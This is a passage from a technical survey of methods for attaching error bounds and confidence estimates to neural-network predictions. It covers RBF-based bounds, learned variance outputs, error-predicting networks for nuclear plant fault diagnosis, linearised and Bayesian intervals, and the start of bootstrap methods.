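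More overlap between units eases the problem. For the simulated reactor, cross-validation selected 75 units for 114 examples, or about 1.5 examples per unit. But it also selected P = 10, which made the units wide, so each one also included many of its neighbours' examples. Neighbouring units then share most of their residuals, however, so the bound cannot follow changes in accuracy over short distances.

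### Averaging the limits

Most inputs activate several units. The bound for output i at an input x is the average of the units' limits, weighted by activation:

CLᵢ(x) = (a₁CL₁ᵢ + a₂CL₂ᵢ + … + a_HCL_Hᵢ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_H).

The single-measurement bound uses the same formula with CL′ₕᵢ in place of CLₕᵢ. At x = 0 in the two-unit example, the activations are 1 and 0.018, so the bound is (1 × 0.21 + 0.018 × 0.91)/1.018, or 0.23. At x = 1 the activations are equal and the bound is the plain average, 0.56. The scaled densities and the bounds at several inputs are:

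| Input x | Density scaled to 0–1 | Bound for the average | Bound for one measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

A sparse unit can affect the bound some distance beyond its own neighbourhood. If the unit at 2 had an effective count of 2 instead of 5, its limit would be 4.7. The bound would rise from 0.56 to 2.4 at x = 1, and from 0.23 to 0.29 even at x = 0, in the middle of the well-supported data.

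Averaging the limits is a practical choice, and the t distribution doesn't justify it. If an input belonged half to a population with a limit of 0.21 and half to one with a limit of 0.91, it would be more natural to average the variances. That means averaging the squares of the limits and taking the square root, which would give 0.66 at x = 1. The VI net's average is never larger than the result of this method, and it is smaller wherever neighbouring units differ in accuracy.

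### Extra outputs without extra training

Each of the M outputs has its own residuals, so each needs its own bound. All the outputs share one density, which brings the number of reliability outputs to M + 1. Max-Act would add one more, but the network already calculates it when computing the density. The simulated reactor's network predicts a product concentration and an outlet temperature, so it needs two bounds and one density. Each of its 75 units stores one limit per output, for a total of 150.

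A summing node multiplies the activations by the stored limits and adds the results to get the numerator. The denominator is the sum of the activations, which the network already computes for the density. A ratio node then divides the numerator by the denominator. Each further output requires only one more summing node and one more ratio node.

Like the density nodes, these nodes need no training. Their connection weights are the limits, calculated from the stored residuals and the activations of the training inputs. Cross-validation takes the most computation, but the engineer has already done it when choosing the structure. The limits apply only to one set of data and units, so an engineer who retrains the network on new records must generate new residuals and recalculate the limits.

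A network can output a density and an interval for each prediction without using RBF units. *Estimação de Limites de Confiança com Redes Neuronais* (Aguiar, 1993, Lisbon) develops models with these outputs from both multilayer perceptrons (networks of sigmoid units) and RBF networks, and tests them on artificial data and on sensor readings from a petrochemical plant.

### Why the bound does not widen away from the data

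At x = −3, three widths beyond the nearest centre, the two-unit network has almost no activation and returns little more than its bias. Yet the single-measurement bound there is 0.21, slightly narrower than the 0.23 at x = 0, where the data are densest.

The activations appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the averaging formula, so only their proportions matter. These proportions are positive and add up to 1, so the average can never exceed the largest stored limit. The two-unit network's bound therefore cannot exceed 0.91 for any input.

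For two units of equal width, the proportions have a familiar form. The activations are exp(−x²) and exp(−(x − 2)²), and the second divided by the first is exp(4x − 4). The bound is therefore

CL′(x) = 0.21 + 0.70 / (1 + e^−(4x − 4)).

This is the S-shaped curve of a sigmoid unit, which climbs from 0.21 on the left to 0.91 on the right and stays there. The RBF units respond only locally, but dividing by their sum makes their responses extend indefinitely, which is the property that made sigmoid networks unsuitable for detecting extrapolation.

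Kramer and colleagues note that, far from every centre, the bound approaches the limit of the "nearest" unit, with distance measured in multiples of each unit's width. This unit can be farther away in absolute distance than another. Suppose a unit at 0 has a width of 1 and a unit at 10 has a width of 2. An input of −5 is 5 widths from the unit at 0 and 7.5 from the unit at 10, so the bound comes from the unit at 0. An input of −20 is 20 widths from the unit at 0 but only 15 from the unit at 10, so the bound comes almost entirely from the unit at 10, on the far side of the data.

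The density avoids this because its denominator contains an extra term for the space outside the units. The bound could include the same term, but that term would need its own limit, and there are no residuals outside the data from which to calculate one. A designer could insert a large number, such as the whole range of the output, and the bound would then widen away from the data. But that width would come from the designer's guess, and a user couldn't tell from the bound where measured errors ended and the guess began.

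Kramer and colleagues intend the user to check the density first, to see whether the network is extrapolating. The bound estimates the prediction's accuracy only if the network is not extrapolating; otherwise the prediction is unreliable and the bound is irrelevant. A display that shows the prediction and its band without the density prevents this check, and the operator sees a narrow, steady band exactly when the plant has left the conditions in the records.

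Error bounds need the same care in gaps within the data. The bound of 0.56 at x = 1 is interpolated from errors measured around 0 and around 2. If the true function has a narrow peak between the two units and no training example lies on it, the residuals do not reflect the peak. As before, only Max-Act gives a warning at x = 1.

### A test with one input

Kramer and colleagues tested the complete design on the sine-shaped function mentioned earlier. Because it has a single input, they could plot the prediction, the band and both extrapolation measures together. The examples came from

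y(x) = 0.5 sin(1.5πx + π/2) + 2.0 + ν,

where ν is normally distributed noise. Between −1 and 1, the true function rises from 2.0 at the edges to a peak of 2.5 in the middle, with a dip to 1.5 on either side. They ran three cases with 50 examples each, tried networks with 2 to 30 units and an overlap of P = 2, and selected the structure by leaving out one example at a time.

| Case | Distribution of x | Standard deviation of noise | Units selected | Behaviour of the band |
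| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant noise | uniform | 0.03 | 8 | contrast case for the other two |
| Growing noise | same x values | 0.045 + 0.04x | 8 | widens to the right |
| Uneven sampling | density 0.5 + 0.45x | 0.03 | 6 | wider near −1 than near 1 |

With constant noise, the network fitted the function well, and networks with 7, 9 or 10 units did almost as well as the one with 8. An idealised version of this case, with evenly spaced units and a network that can match the function, gives some idea of the band's width. A unit away from the ends would have an effective count of about 11 and a residual standard deviation of about 0.033, which gives a limit of ±0.077. A limit covering the noise alone would be ±0.059. The calculated limit is wider, and so more cautious, partly because it counts the error in the fitted function twice, once in the residuals from left-out examples and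 again in the 1/nₕ under the root.

This case also showed where each measure indicated extrapolation. Max-Act fell below 0.5 when x was below −1.27 or above 1.09, and the density fell below its threshold of 0.554 when x was below −1.1 or above 0.99. The examples came from the interval between −1 and 1, so the density's limits were off by 0.1 on the left and 0.01 on the right, while Max-Act's were too wide by 0.27 and 0.09.

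Much of Max-Act's error probably comes from the rule for choosing widths. With 8 evenly spaced units, the outermost centres are at ±0.875. An inner unit has a neighbour 0.25 away on each side, so its width is 0.25. An outermost unit has neighbours on only one side, at distances of 0.25 and 0.5, so its width is √((0.25² + 0.5²)/2), or 0.40. Its activation falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.83 widths, which is at ±1.20. The reported limits are −1.27 and 1.09, one slightly further out than this and the other slightly closer in, which would be expected if the clustering spaced the centres a little unevenly. The units therefore reach furthest at the edge of the data, where the extrapolation measure should be strictest.

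In the case with growing noise, the extrapolation measures looked much the same as before, because the x values had not changed. The band widened with the noise, but it can't widen as much as the noise grows. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.005 at the left end to 0.085 at the right, a factor of 17. In the idealised version, the leftmost unit averages over a stretch where the noise is already growing, so its estimate is about 0.018. The rightmost unit's estimate is about 0.074, only about 4 times as large. The band would therefore be more than three times too wide at the left end and slightly too narrow at the right.

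Uneven sampling also widens the band. The noise is constant, but the units near −1 have few examples, which raises both t and the 1/nₕ term. The residuals there are probably larger too, because leaving out one of a few examples changes the fitted function more than leaving out one of many. Of the two extrapolation measures, the density reflected the uneven sampling and Max-Act did not.

Each of the three cases provides only one set of examples and a plot as evidence. Kramer and colleagues state that 95% of values should lie within the band, but they did not take new measurements and count how many fell within it.

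### The assumptions behind the 95%

The formulas require the residuals to be independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their variance to be constant within each unit. The band can change width only because the variance may differ between units. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge only the assumptions of normality and zero mean.

A non-zero mean residual affects the interval for the average most. Suppose the network's predictions are 0.2 too low for all of 100 noise-free examples around a unit. The residual standard deviation s, taken around zero, is then about 0.2. The limit for the average is 1.98 × 0.2/√100, or 0.04, so the true value lies five times as far from the prediction as the interval extends. More examples would only narrow the interval further, because the formula treats the misfit as random scatter that cancels out. The limit for a single measurement is 0.40,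 twice the misfit, so that interval covers the true value. Its formula allows for a non-zero mean by adding the variance of the mean, s²/nₕ, to that of a single measurement, but this term shrinks as examples accumulate and a systematic misfit doesn't. The interval still covers the true value because the misfit has already inflated s.

The assumption of normality, by contrast, matters more for the prediction interval. Averages of many residuals tend towards a normal distribution even if the individual residuals don't follow one, but the prediction interval is for a single measurement, which isn't averaged. If a faulty analyser occasionally produces a wild value, the prediction interval will be too wide for ordinary readings and still too narrow for the wild ones.

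The paper does not discuss independence separately, and plant records often violate it. When a sensor drifts, successive readings err in the same direction. If 20 residuals around a unit consist of 5 groups of 4 nearly identical values, they carry about as much information as 5 residuals. The limit for the average should be 1.2 s, but the formula gives 0.5 s. Leaving out one example at a time makes the problem worse, because the other three members of its group stay in the training data and help the network predict the example, including its error.

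The assumption that variance is constant within a unit fails whenever the noise changes over a distance comparable to the unit's width, as it does at the left end of the growing-noise case. Uneven data also cause problems, and Rodrigues Neto, Roisenberg and Schwedersky Neto (2009), in *Análise e expansão de uma arquitetura neural capaz de calcular sua própria confiabilidade*, reworked the VI net to improve its coverage where the density of the training data varies.

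## Can a network be trained to predict its own error?

The VI net calculates its error bounds from stored residuals after training. Two designs from the mid-1990s instead train a network to predict the error. One adds an output for the noise variance, and the other adds a second network that predicts the errors of the first. Neither needs RBF units, so engineers who already used sigmoid networks could use either design.

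Ordinary training compares each output with a measured value, but plant records don't include the noise variance. A single residual isn't enough to determine it either, because the residual may be small by chance.

### A second output for the variance

In 1994, Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, got round the missing target by choosing a training criterion that is lowest when the variance is right. They assume that measurements scatter normally around the network's prediction, with a variance σ² that depends on the input. Making the training data as probable as possible under this assumption means minimising the sum, over all training examples, of

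L = ½[r²/σ² + ln σ²],

where r is the residual. (The full expression also has a constant, which doesn't affect training.) The first term grows if the network gives a small variance and the residual turns out large. The second grows with the variance itself, and without it the network could lower the loss by giving an enormous variance everywhere.

To find the best variance at one input, write v for σ² and R for the expected squared residual there. The expected loss is ½(R/v + ln v), and its slope with respect to v is (v − R)/(2v²). The slope is negative when v is below R and positive when v is above it, so the loss is lowest at v = R. For a residual of 0.2, whose square is 0.04, three choices of σ give:

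| σ | r²/σ² | ln σ² | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | −4.61 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | −3.22 | −1.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | −1.83 | −0.79 |

Halving the correct σ costs 0.81 and doubling it costs 0.32, so the criterion penalises overconfidence more heavily than caution.

The expected squared residual, R, includes the network's misfit as well as the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the prediction is always 0.1 too low, R is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 and the learned σ is 0.22. Roughly ±2σ therefore serves as a 95% prediction interval, but not as a confidence interval, because σ doesn't separate the misfit from the noise.

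The variance output passes through an exponential function, which keeps it positive. It also has its own hidden layer, connected both to the inputs and to the hidden units that produce the prediction. Nix and Weigend got worse results from a simpler network that connected the variance output directly to those hidden units. Those units are trained to predict the average output, and the noise may vary in a different pattern.

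During training, each example changes the prediction's weights in proportion to r/σ², where r is the residual and σ² is the predicted variance. A given residual therefore counts 16 times as much where σ is 0.1 as where it is 0.4. Nix and Weigend regard this as an advantage, because training gives more weight to regions where the network can be accurate and noisy outliers affect it less. The variance's weights change in proportion to (r² − σ²)/σ², which raises the variance when the squared residual exceeds it and lowers it when the squared residual is smaller. This amounts to fitting the squared residuals as if they were an ordinary output.

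### Why the learned variance comes out too small

Training residuals are smaller than the errors on new data, which is why the VI net takes its residuals from left-out examples. A variance output that trains on the same examples as the prediction learns the smaller values. In the extreme case, the network passes exactly through a lone measurement, so the residual is zero and the loss has no lower limit as σ shrinks. With both r and σ at 0.001, the loss for that example is −6.4, compared with −1.11 when both are 0.2. A flexible network can thus gain a great deal by fitting a few examples exactly and reporting near-certainty about them. (Bayesian methods reduce the bias by averaging over many plausible functions instead of picking one.)

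Nix and Weigend guard against this with separate data and training in stages:

1. They split the data at random into halves A and B, hold the variance constant and train the prediction on A. Training stops when the squared error on B reaches its minimum.
2. They freeze the prediction and train the variance output on the squared residuals of B, using A to decide when to stop.
3. They split the data afresh into A′ and B′, free all the weights and minimise the full loss on A′, stopping when the loss on B′ reaches its minimum.

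The exchange of halves in the second stage protects most against bias, because the prediction has not fitted the noise in B. The third stage loses this protection because both outputs learn from A′, and only early stopping limits the overfitting. Nix and Weigend also warn that when data are few and noisy, the fitted function depends considerably on the particular split. They suggest averaging several networks trained on resampled data. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* similarly states that a method for estimating both the mean and the variance assumes a sufficiently large data set.

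### An artificial function and a laser

Their first test used 1,000 examples of the function sin(3x)·sin(5x), with noise whose standard deviation varied between 0.14 and 1.01. Because they had generated the data, they could compare the network with the true function and the true noise on 100,000 new examples. The squared error, as a fraction of the output's overall variance, was 0.593 after the first stage and 0.570 after the third, compared with 0.563 for the true function. Some of the improvement may come from the fresh split rather than the weighting by variance, since about half of A′ consists of examples not yet used to train the prediction.

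The learned σ had a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the residuals on new data, nearly as high as the 0.58 for the true σ. Neither correlation is high because a standard deviation describes the typical size of an error, and individual errors scatter widely around it. An operator therefore cannot use a reliability estimate of this kind to determine how wrong one particular prediction is.

The second, harder test used 1,000 intensity readings from a laser, which a Santa Fe Institute forecasting competition had made a standard problem. The network predicted each value from the previous 25. The only known noise was rounding to the nearest whole number, so σ mostly had to represent errors in the network's own fit.

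| | Artificial function, new data | Laser, training data | Laser, new data | Normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residuals within σ | 67.0% | 69.4% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Residuals within 2σ | 94.6% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Correlation of σ with size of residual | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.37 | |

On the laser's training data, the predicted variance looks almost perfect. On new data, 12% of the residuals exceeded 2σ, when fewer than 5% should have. The squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, was about ten times higher on new data than on the training data. The network had learned to predict variance from the smaller training errors, so it underestimated the errors on new data. The predicted variance was still of some use as a relative signal, since it was larger towards the edge of the region that the laser's readings occupy and around sudden changes in the intensity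 of the laser's oscillation.

### Learning the prediction and the variance at the same time

Nix and Weigend's second reason for training in stages was to avoid treating early prediction errors as noise in the data. Early in training, the prediction is bad almost everywhere. If the variance output is already active, it assigns high variance to the worst regions. The 1/σ² weighting then discounts those regions, and the network never learns to predict there.

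Many later users of the method skipped the stages. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) trained both outputs together from the start on 1,000 points from a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of only 0.01. The network failed to learn the wave, and longer training didn't help. A similar network trained on plain squared error learned it well. The failed network's σ was large wherever its prediction was wrong, so its error estimates were in a sense accurate, even though the errors were avoidable.

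They explain the trap with a small calculation. The data are 100 measurements scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model can give each group its own variance but must predict a single value for both. A prediction near 2, with a small variance for the first group and a large one for the second, gives a total loss of about 139. A prediction near 5 gives a much lower loss, about −19. However, the loss rises on the way from 2 to 5, so a network that starts near 2 and moves only in directions that reduce the loss stays there.

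Sluijterman and colleagues found that a warm-up, in which the variance stays fixed while the network learns the prediction, fixed the failure on the sine wave. This is the first of Nix and Weigend's training stages, which they had said was important but had not shown to be. After this stage, Sluijterman and colleagues saw no substantial difference between freezing the prediction and continuing to train both outputs. In theory, continuing to train both should help, because giving noisy measurements less weight makes the estimate more precise. The gain in Nix and Weigend's artificial test may therefore depend on noise that varies as strongly as theirs did.

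Their own addition is to regularise the mean and variance outputs separately. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, which keeps the fitted function smooth. Most users apply the same penalty to both outputs, but the mean and the variance need not be equally smooth. If the noise is constant, the ideal variance function is flat, even when the mean varies sharply. For a linear model, they derive that the best penalty is inversely proportional to the sum of the squared true coefficients, which can differ considerably between the mean and the log variance.

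They also tested different variance penalties on a simple curve, y = x², with noise that grew towards the edges, skipping the warm-up and keeping the penalty on the prediction constant. With the strongest variance penalty, the network missed the change in the noise. With a moderate one, it learned both the curve and the noise. With a weaker one, it raised the variance on the right-hand side instead of learning the curve there, and with none, it did not learn the curve at all. Penalizing the variance more heavily than the prediction also let the network learn the sine wave without a warm-up, which they could not achieve with equal penalties.

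On standard regression data sets, they chose the penalties by cross-validation and report that separate regularisation together with a warm-up can significantly improve results. None of the three training strategies they compared swaps the halves of the data. A warm-up keeps the network from leaving difficult regions poorly fitted, but the variance can still be fitted to residuals that the prediction has already shrunk. The method remains in use, and *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models* (Sluijterman, 2025) adds an experiment on estimating people's ages.

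### A second network for the errors

Keehoon Kim and Eric Bartlett of Iowa State University trained a second network to predict the main network's errors, without changing the main network. They wanted a system that would advise control-room operators at a nuclear power station by identifying transients (disturbances such as a pump failure or a broken steam line) and reporting how reliable each diagnosis was.

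The group first tried David Wolpert's method of stacked generalisation. *Neural Network Recognition of Nuclear Power Plant Transients* (Bartlett, Danofsky and colleagues, 1993) describes an adviser for ten simulated transients at the San Onofre station in California. Its main network takes 33 plant readings and returns a four-digit code for the transient. To measure error on patterns the network had not seen, the group left out each of the 113 training patterns in turn, trained on the other 112 and recorded how far the output for the missing pattern was from the correct code. The VI net gets its residuals in the same way, but here they became training targets for a second network. Its 66 inputs were the 33 readings and the 33 differences between them and the nearest remaining pattern.

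The differences give the error network some information about extrapolation, because a large difference means that the training data contained nothing similar. They serve a similar purpose to Max-Act, but the network has to learn from examples what a large difference implies.

The adviser eventually diagnosed all ten transients correctly, with delays ranging from zero to about a minute. Bartlett and colleagues counted a diagnosis as assured once the predicted error fell below 0.1. In six cases the predicted error was below that threshold as soon as the diagnosis was correct. In three others it took a further 1, 31 and 63 seconds. The 63-second delay came in a simulation of a stuck-open safety valve with emergency injection blocked, the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. The adviser had diagnosed it correctly at once, but another minute of uncertainty in such an accident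 could have serious consequences.

The tenth case was a turbine trip. The adviser identified it within a second, but the predicted error stayed high to the end. This was the only transient that started from 50% power rather than 100%. Bartlett and colleagues defend the high value as a sensible response to sparse data and expect more training at that power level to lower it. The argument is plausible, but one case can't establish it. They also tested the adviser on the same ten simulated runs from which they had selected the training patterns, so the test shows little about how it would perform in a new accident. The timings start from the correct diagnosis, so they leave out the most dangerous combination, a wrong diagnosis with a low predicted error.

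Training a network 113 times also took a lot of computation. Kim (1994), in *Reliability assessment of nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic systems using artificial neural networks*, developed a simpler error network, which he called error estimation by series association, and ways of splitting the data that took less computation. *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* describes the design, in which the error network receives the original inputs and the main network's output but no longer uses the nearest pattern. For the San Onofre adviser, this would mean 37 inputs instead of 66.

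The main network's output can make the errors easier to learn, even though it is determined by the inputs and so adds no information in principle. An output of 0.5 where the code requires 0 or 1 is an obvious sign of a possible error. Without that output, the error network would have to learn from the inputs alone where the main network produces such intermediate values. However, the design gives up the explicit distance to the nearest training pattern, which is the most direct evidence of extrapolation.

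Kim and Bartlett tested series association on a simple nonlinear function and then on fault diagnosis. *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation by series association* describes the largest test, which covered 33 scenarios of 25 transients at the Duane Arnold station in Iowa, with varying severity and added noise. It reports that series association gave more accurate confidence information than the earlier schemes, with considerably less computation. Varying the severity makes this a better test than the San Onofre one, but it still covers only kinds of transient that the adviser had been built to recognise.

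What an error network learns depends on its training target. Bartlett and colleagues used the signed difference between the output and the correct answer. If the residuals at some input are +0.2 and −0.2 equally often, their average is zero, so a network trained by least squares on signed errors will predict no error there. If it is trained on squared errors instead, it will predict 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Signed targets therefore capture systematic misfit but not noise, which makes them better suited to a simulator, whose records contain little noise, than to a real plant.

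If a network can predict a systematic error, it can also subtract it. In *Combined Neural Networks for Time Series Analysis*, Ginzburg and Horn train a secondary network to learn the first network's deviations on the training set and use it to improve the forecasts. The errors that remain after this correction are by design the ones the second network could not predict, so only their typical size is left to estimate.

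### Confidence in a class

A classifier's outputs already approximate class probabilities, so it may not need a separate error estimate. The simplest confidence measure is the largest output. An engineer can set a threshold and withhold any diagnosis whose largest output falls below it. If the outputs were the true probabilities, no other rule would give fewer mistakes for the same number of withheld cases.

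More elaborate measures divide the outputs by their sum, or calculate their entropy, which is high when several classes are about equally likely. These often indicate reliability no better than the largest output does, and dividing by the sum can hide the fact that every output was low. Outputs of 0.04, 0.005 and 0.005, which indicate that the input fits none of the classes, become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which suggest fairly high confidence in the first class.

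Rejecting diagnoses whose largest output falls below a threshold is dangerous when one class is rare, as faults usually are. If a quarter of all engines are faulty, a reading that is equally typical of faulty and normal engines correctly gets an output of 0.75 for "normal". To get 0.75 for "faulty", a reading must be nine times as typical of faulty engines as of normal ones. Correct "faulty" diagnoses therefore tend to have lower outputs than correct "normal" ones, so the threshold rejects them first.

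Suppose a network classifies 100 engines, 25 of them faulty. It labels 12 of the faulty engines correctly, with a largest output of 0.6, and labels the other 13 normal, with a largest output of 0.8. Of the 75 normal engines, it labels 60 normal at 0.8 and 15 faulty at 0.6, so 72 of its 100 diagnoses are correct. A threshold of 0.7 withholds all 27 fault diagnoses and leaves 73 cases, of which 60 are correct, so accuracy rises to 82%. But the network now reports no faults, and it passes 13 faulty engines as normal with high confidence. If a mechanic inspects every withheld case, the threshold just adds some labour, but if the system simply gives no diagnosis for those cases, it no longer detects faults, despite its higher measured accuracy.

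An engineer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each class, or by weighing the consequences of a missed fault against those of a false alarm. An engineer can also subtract from the largest output a measure of how much several retrained networks disagree. This accounts for uncertainty in the outputs themselves, which the largest output alone does not reflect.

### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

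A learned error estimate is a prediction like any other, and it comes from the same training inputs. Take a network with one input, temperature, and suppose its variance output has learned

ln σ² = −3 − 1.5·tanh((T − 400)/10)

from records between 380 K and 420 K. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. At 380 K, σ is 0.46, at 400 K it is 0.22 and at 420 K it is 0.11, because the measurements become less noisy as the reactor gets hotter. At 470 K the hidden unit has levelled off and σ is 0.105. It is also 0.105 at 1,000 K. The network thus reports its smallest error where it has no data.

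The VI net's error bound levels off in the same way, but its density output indicates when an input is unlike the training data. Nix and Weigend's network has no such output, so an engineer who uses it needs a separate check on the inputs. A larger σ near the edge of the laser data doesn't remove this need, because the network could learn it from training examples near that edge.

According to Kim, a high predicted error can show that the network needs more training data. This works if the error network outputs a high value for unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the turbine trip at 50% power, but nothing in the training ensures that it will. Leaving out one pattern at a time mostly produces errors close to other patterns, so the error network gets few examples of errors far from them. Leaving out a whole transient, or every run at one power level, would supply such examples, and the error network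 could then learn from the differences between an input and its nearest pattern. It would still learn only about the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone had thought to leave out.

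## How can a bound include doubt about the fitted network?

A learned noise variance doesn't account for the different networks that the same records could have produced. Suppose the only measurements are outputs of 1, 0 and 1 at inputs of −1, 0 and 1. The functions x², |x| and (1 − cos πx)/2 all pass through the three points, and a flexible network can come close to any of them. At x = 2, the functions give 4, 2 and 0. This disagreement can't be detected from the residuals, which are zero for all three functions.

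Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, trace this model uncertainty to several sources. Another set of records would contain different inputs and noise. Training may settle in one of several local minima or stop too early, and the structure of the network may be wrong. Training on the same data can also produce different networks because, as Sluijterman notes, it starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order.

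### Linearisation

The oldest way to measure this doubt comes from regression statistics. Take a model with a single weight, y = wx, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the squares of the training inputs add up to 10. The least-squares estimate of w then has a variance of 0.1²/10 = 0.001. The prediction is the estimated weight times x, so its standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) is √0.001 = 0.032 at x = 1 and 0.158 at x = 5. Unlike the VI net's bound, this one widens with distance.

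With the noise included, the standard deviation of a new measurement around the prediction is √(0.01 + 0.001) = 0.105 at x = 1 and √(0.01 + 0.025) = 0.187 at x = 5.

At x = 0 the standard error is zero because every line of the form y = wx passes through the origin, though the true function may not. The calculation includes doubt about the weight but assumes that the form of the model is correct.

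With many weights, the variance of the prediction is

gᵀH⁻¹g.

The vector g contains the sensitivity of the output at x to each weight. The matrix H (here not the number of units) contains the second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, where the error is the sum of squared residuals divided by twice the noise variance. In the example, g = x and H = 10/0.01 = 1,000, which gives x²/1,000 as before. The variance is large if some change in the weights would change the prediction a lot but barely worsen the fit to the training data.

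A network's output isn't linear in its weights, so linearisation approximates it with a linear function near the fitted weights. Backpropagation computes how sensitive the output is to each weight. Chryssolouris, Lee and Ramsey published confidence intervals for neural networks in 1996, assuming normally distributed errors. Hwang and Ding's *Prediction Intervals for Artificial Neural Networks* (1997) covers the large-sample theory, addresses the problem that different weights can give the same function, and applies the intervals to forecasting electric load.

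Rivals and Personnaz checked the approximation on a simulated process in *Construction of Confidence Intervals in Neural Modeling Using a Linear Taylor Expansion*. They generated 50 measurements from a network with two hidden units and fitted a network of the same structure. To find the true variance of the prediction, they repeated the fit on 10,000 new data sets. The linearised variance was close to the true one. The conditions were favourable, though, because the fitted network could match the true function exactly and had only seven weights.

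The widening in the one-weight example doesn't occur in every network. In a network with one input and sigmoid units, every unit levels off far from the data. Small changes in the weights that feed the units then have no effect on the output, and only the output weights and the bias matter. The sensitivities become constant, so the standard error does too. The better the training data determine the level of this plateau, the lower the standard error there. In an RBF network with fixed centres and widths, the standard error far from the data is that of the bias alone.

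### When the curvature matrix is useless

Suppose the model for the plant whose operators always raise the pressure with the temperature is y = w₁T + w₂P, with both inputs scaled so that 0 is the normal value. If T and P are equal in every record and the squares of each add up to 10, all four entries of H are 1,000 and the matrix has no inverse. The records then determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. If T and P differ very slightly, the inverse exists and gives a very large standard error for predictions at high temperature and low pressure. This large error is correct, because the records contain almost no information about that combination.

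However, H is often close to singular in a network with superfluous units. Rivals and Personnaz describe a hidden unit that has levelled off at every training input. Its output weight then has the same effect as the bias, and its input weights have no effect. Where the error has almost no curvature, the formula allows weight changes far too large for the linear approximation to hold. Rounding errors in the inverse can also make the result meaningless.

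They therefore proposed testing for this before using the intervals. For each training example, they calculate the variance of the fitted value as a fraction of the noise variance. No fraction can exceed 1, and the fractions must add up to the number of weights. They applied the tests to a network that predicted the elasticity of a material from two structural measurements, using 69 examples. With five hidden units and 23 weights, the fractions added up to 23.1 and two of them were above 1 (1.002 and 1.02). Even discrepancies this small are impossible in an exact calculation, and this network overfitted badly in a region without examples.

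A network with two hidden units passed. Its standard error exceeded the estimated noise standard deviation of 0.139 in two areas at the edge of the input range, and Rivals and Personnaz concluded that its output could not be trusted there. In this case linearisation did reveal where data were thin. But their noise estimate is questionable, because repeated measurements had earlier given them a standard deviation of 0.184, which would have made the intervals about a third wider.

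The method also needs enough data. Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, advise collecting more when there are too few examples, because the noise estimate and the sensitivities become unreliable. De Veaux, Ungar (a co-designer of the VI net) and two colleagues found in simulations in 1998 that, on small data sets, fully trained networks gave unreliable intervals, while stopping the training early could make the intervals too wide. They recommended weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which also makes H easier to invert.

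### A prior on the weights

In 1992, David MacKay used a probabilistic interpretation of weight decay to calculate Bayesian error bars for networks. The penalty (α/2)Σw² corresponds to assuming, before seeing the data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/α. Combining this assumption, called the prior, with the data gives a posterior distribution over the weights, which MacKay approximated with a normal distribution around the most probable weights. Dybowski and Roberts give the resulting variance of a new measurement as the noise variance plus gᵀA⁻¹g, where A is H with α added to each diagonal entry.

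In the example with temperature and pressure, a prior standard deviation of 1 means α = 1. This raises the diagonal entries from 1,000 to 1,001 and makes the matrix invertible. At T = P = 1, a combination typical of the records, the standard error is √(2/2,001) = 0.032, so the prior has practically no effect. At T = 1 and P = −1, the standard error is √2 = 1.41. It comes entirely from the prior, and a prior standard deviation of 10 would have made it 14.1. The plant has never run in these conditions, so the engineer cannot check this number against the records. MacKay's method can estimate α from the data, but only the weights that the data determine contribute to the estimate.

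For classification, the Bayesian approach averages the class probability over the plausible weights instead of attaching an interval to it. Suppose the weighted sum that enters the final sigmoid is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. MacKay's approximation divides this sum by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the sum's variance. With v = 2 the probability falls to 0.82, and with v = 10 to 0.71. Dybowski and Roberts argue that a separate interval around the probability is then redundant for making a decision, because the averaging has already moved the probability towards one half to account for the doubt. That is true for the decision, but an operator who sees 0.71 can't tell whether the reading is typical of two overlapping faults or is one that the network has hardly any data on.

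Bishop and Qazaz used the same averaging to correct the downward bias in the learned noise variance. In *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray give the correction as an extra term, ½ ln|H|, in the training criterion for the variance. Here H is the curvature matrix, including the weight penalty, and |H| is its determinant.

The simplest case, n measurements of one quantity, shows why this works. Let S be the sum of squared deviations from their mean. The usual criterion, ½[S/σ² + n ln σ²], is lowest at σ² = S/n. The curvature with respect to the fitted mean is n/σ², so the extra term is ½ ln n − ½ ln σ². Adding it turns n ln σ² into (n − 1) ln σ², which moves the minimum to S/(n − 1), the standard unbiased estimate. Dybowski and Roberts report that Bishop and Qazaz tested their version on 100 artificial data sets of only ten points each and estimated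 the noise variance better than maximum likelihood did.

These calculations still describe only the region around a single fit. If training could have ended in a very different local minimum, neither H nor A reflects that. Monte Carlo methods, which average over many sampled sets of weights, can reduce this problem, but they require much more computation.

### Retraining on resampled data

The bootstrap measures the doubt directly by training many networks and comparing them. Statisticians developed it for estimates whose accuracy they couldn't calculate with a formula, and Paass, in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, applied it to networks early on. Tom Heskes combined it in 1997 with a separate estimate of the noise. His method, in *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, has six steps:

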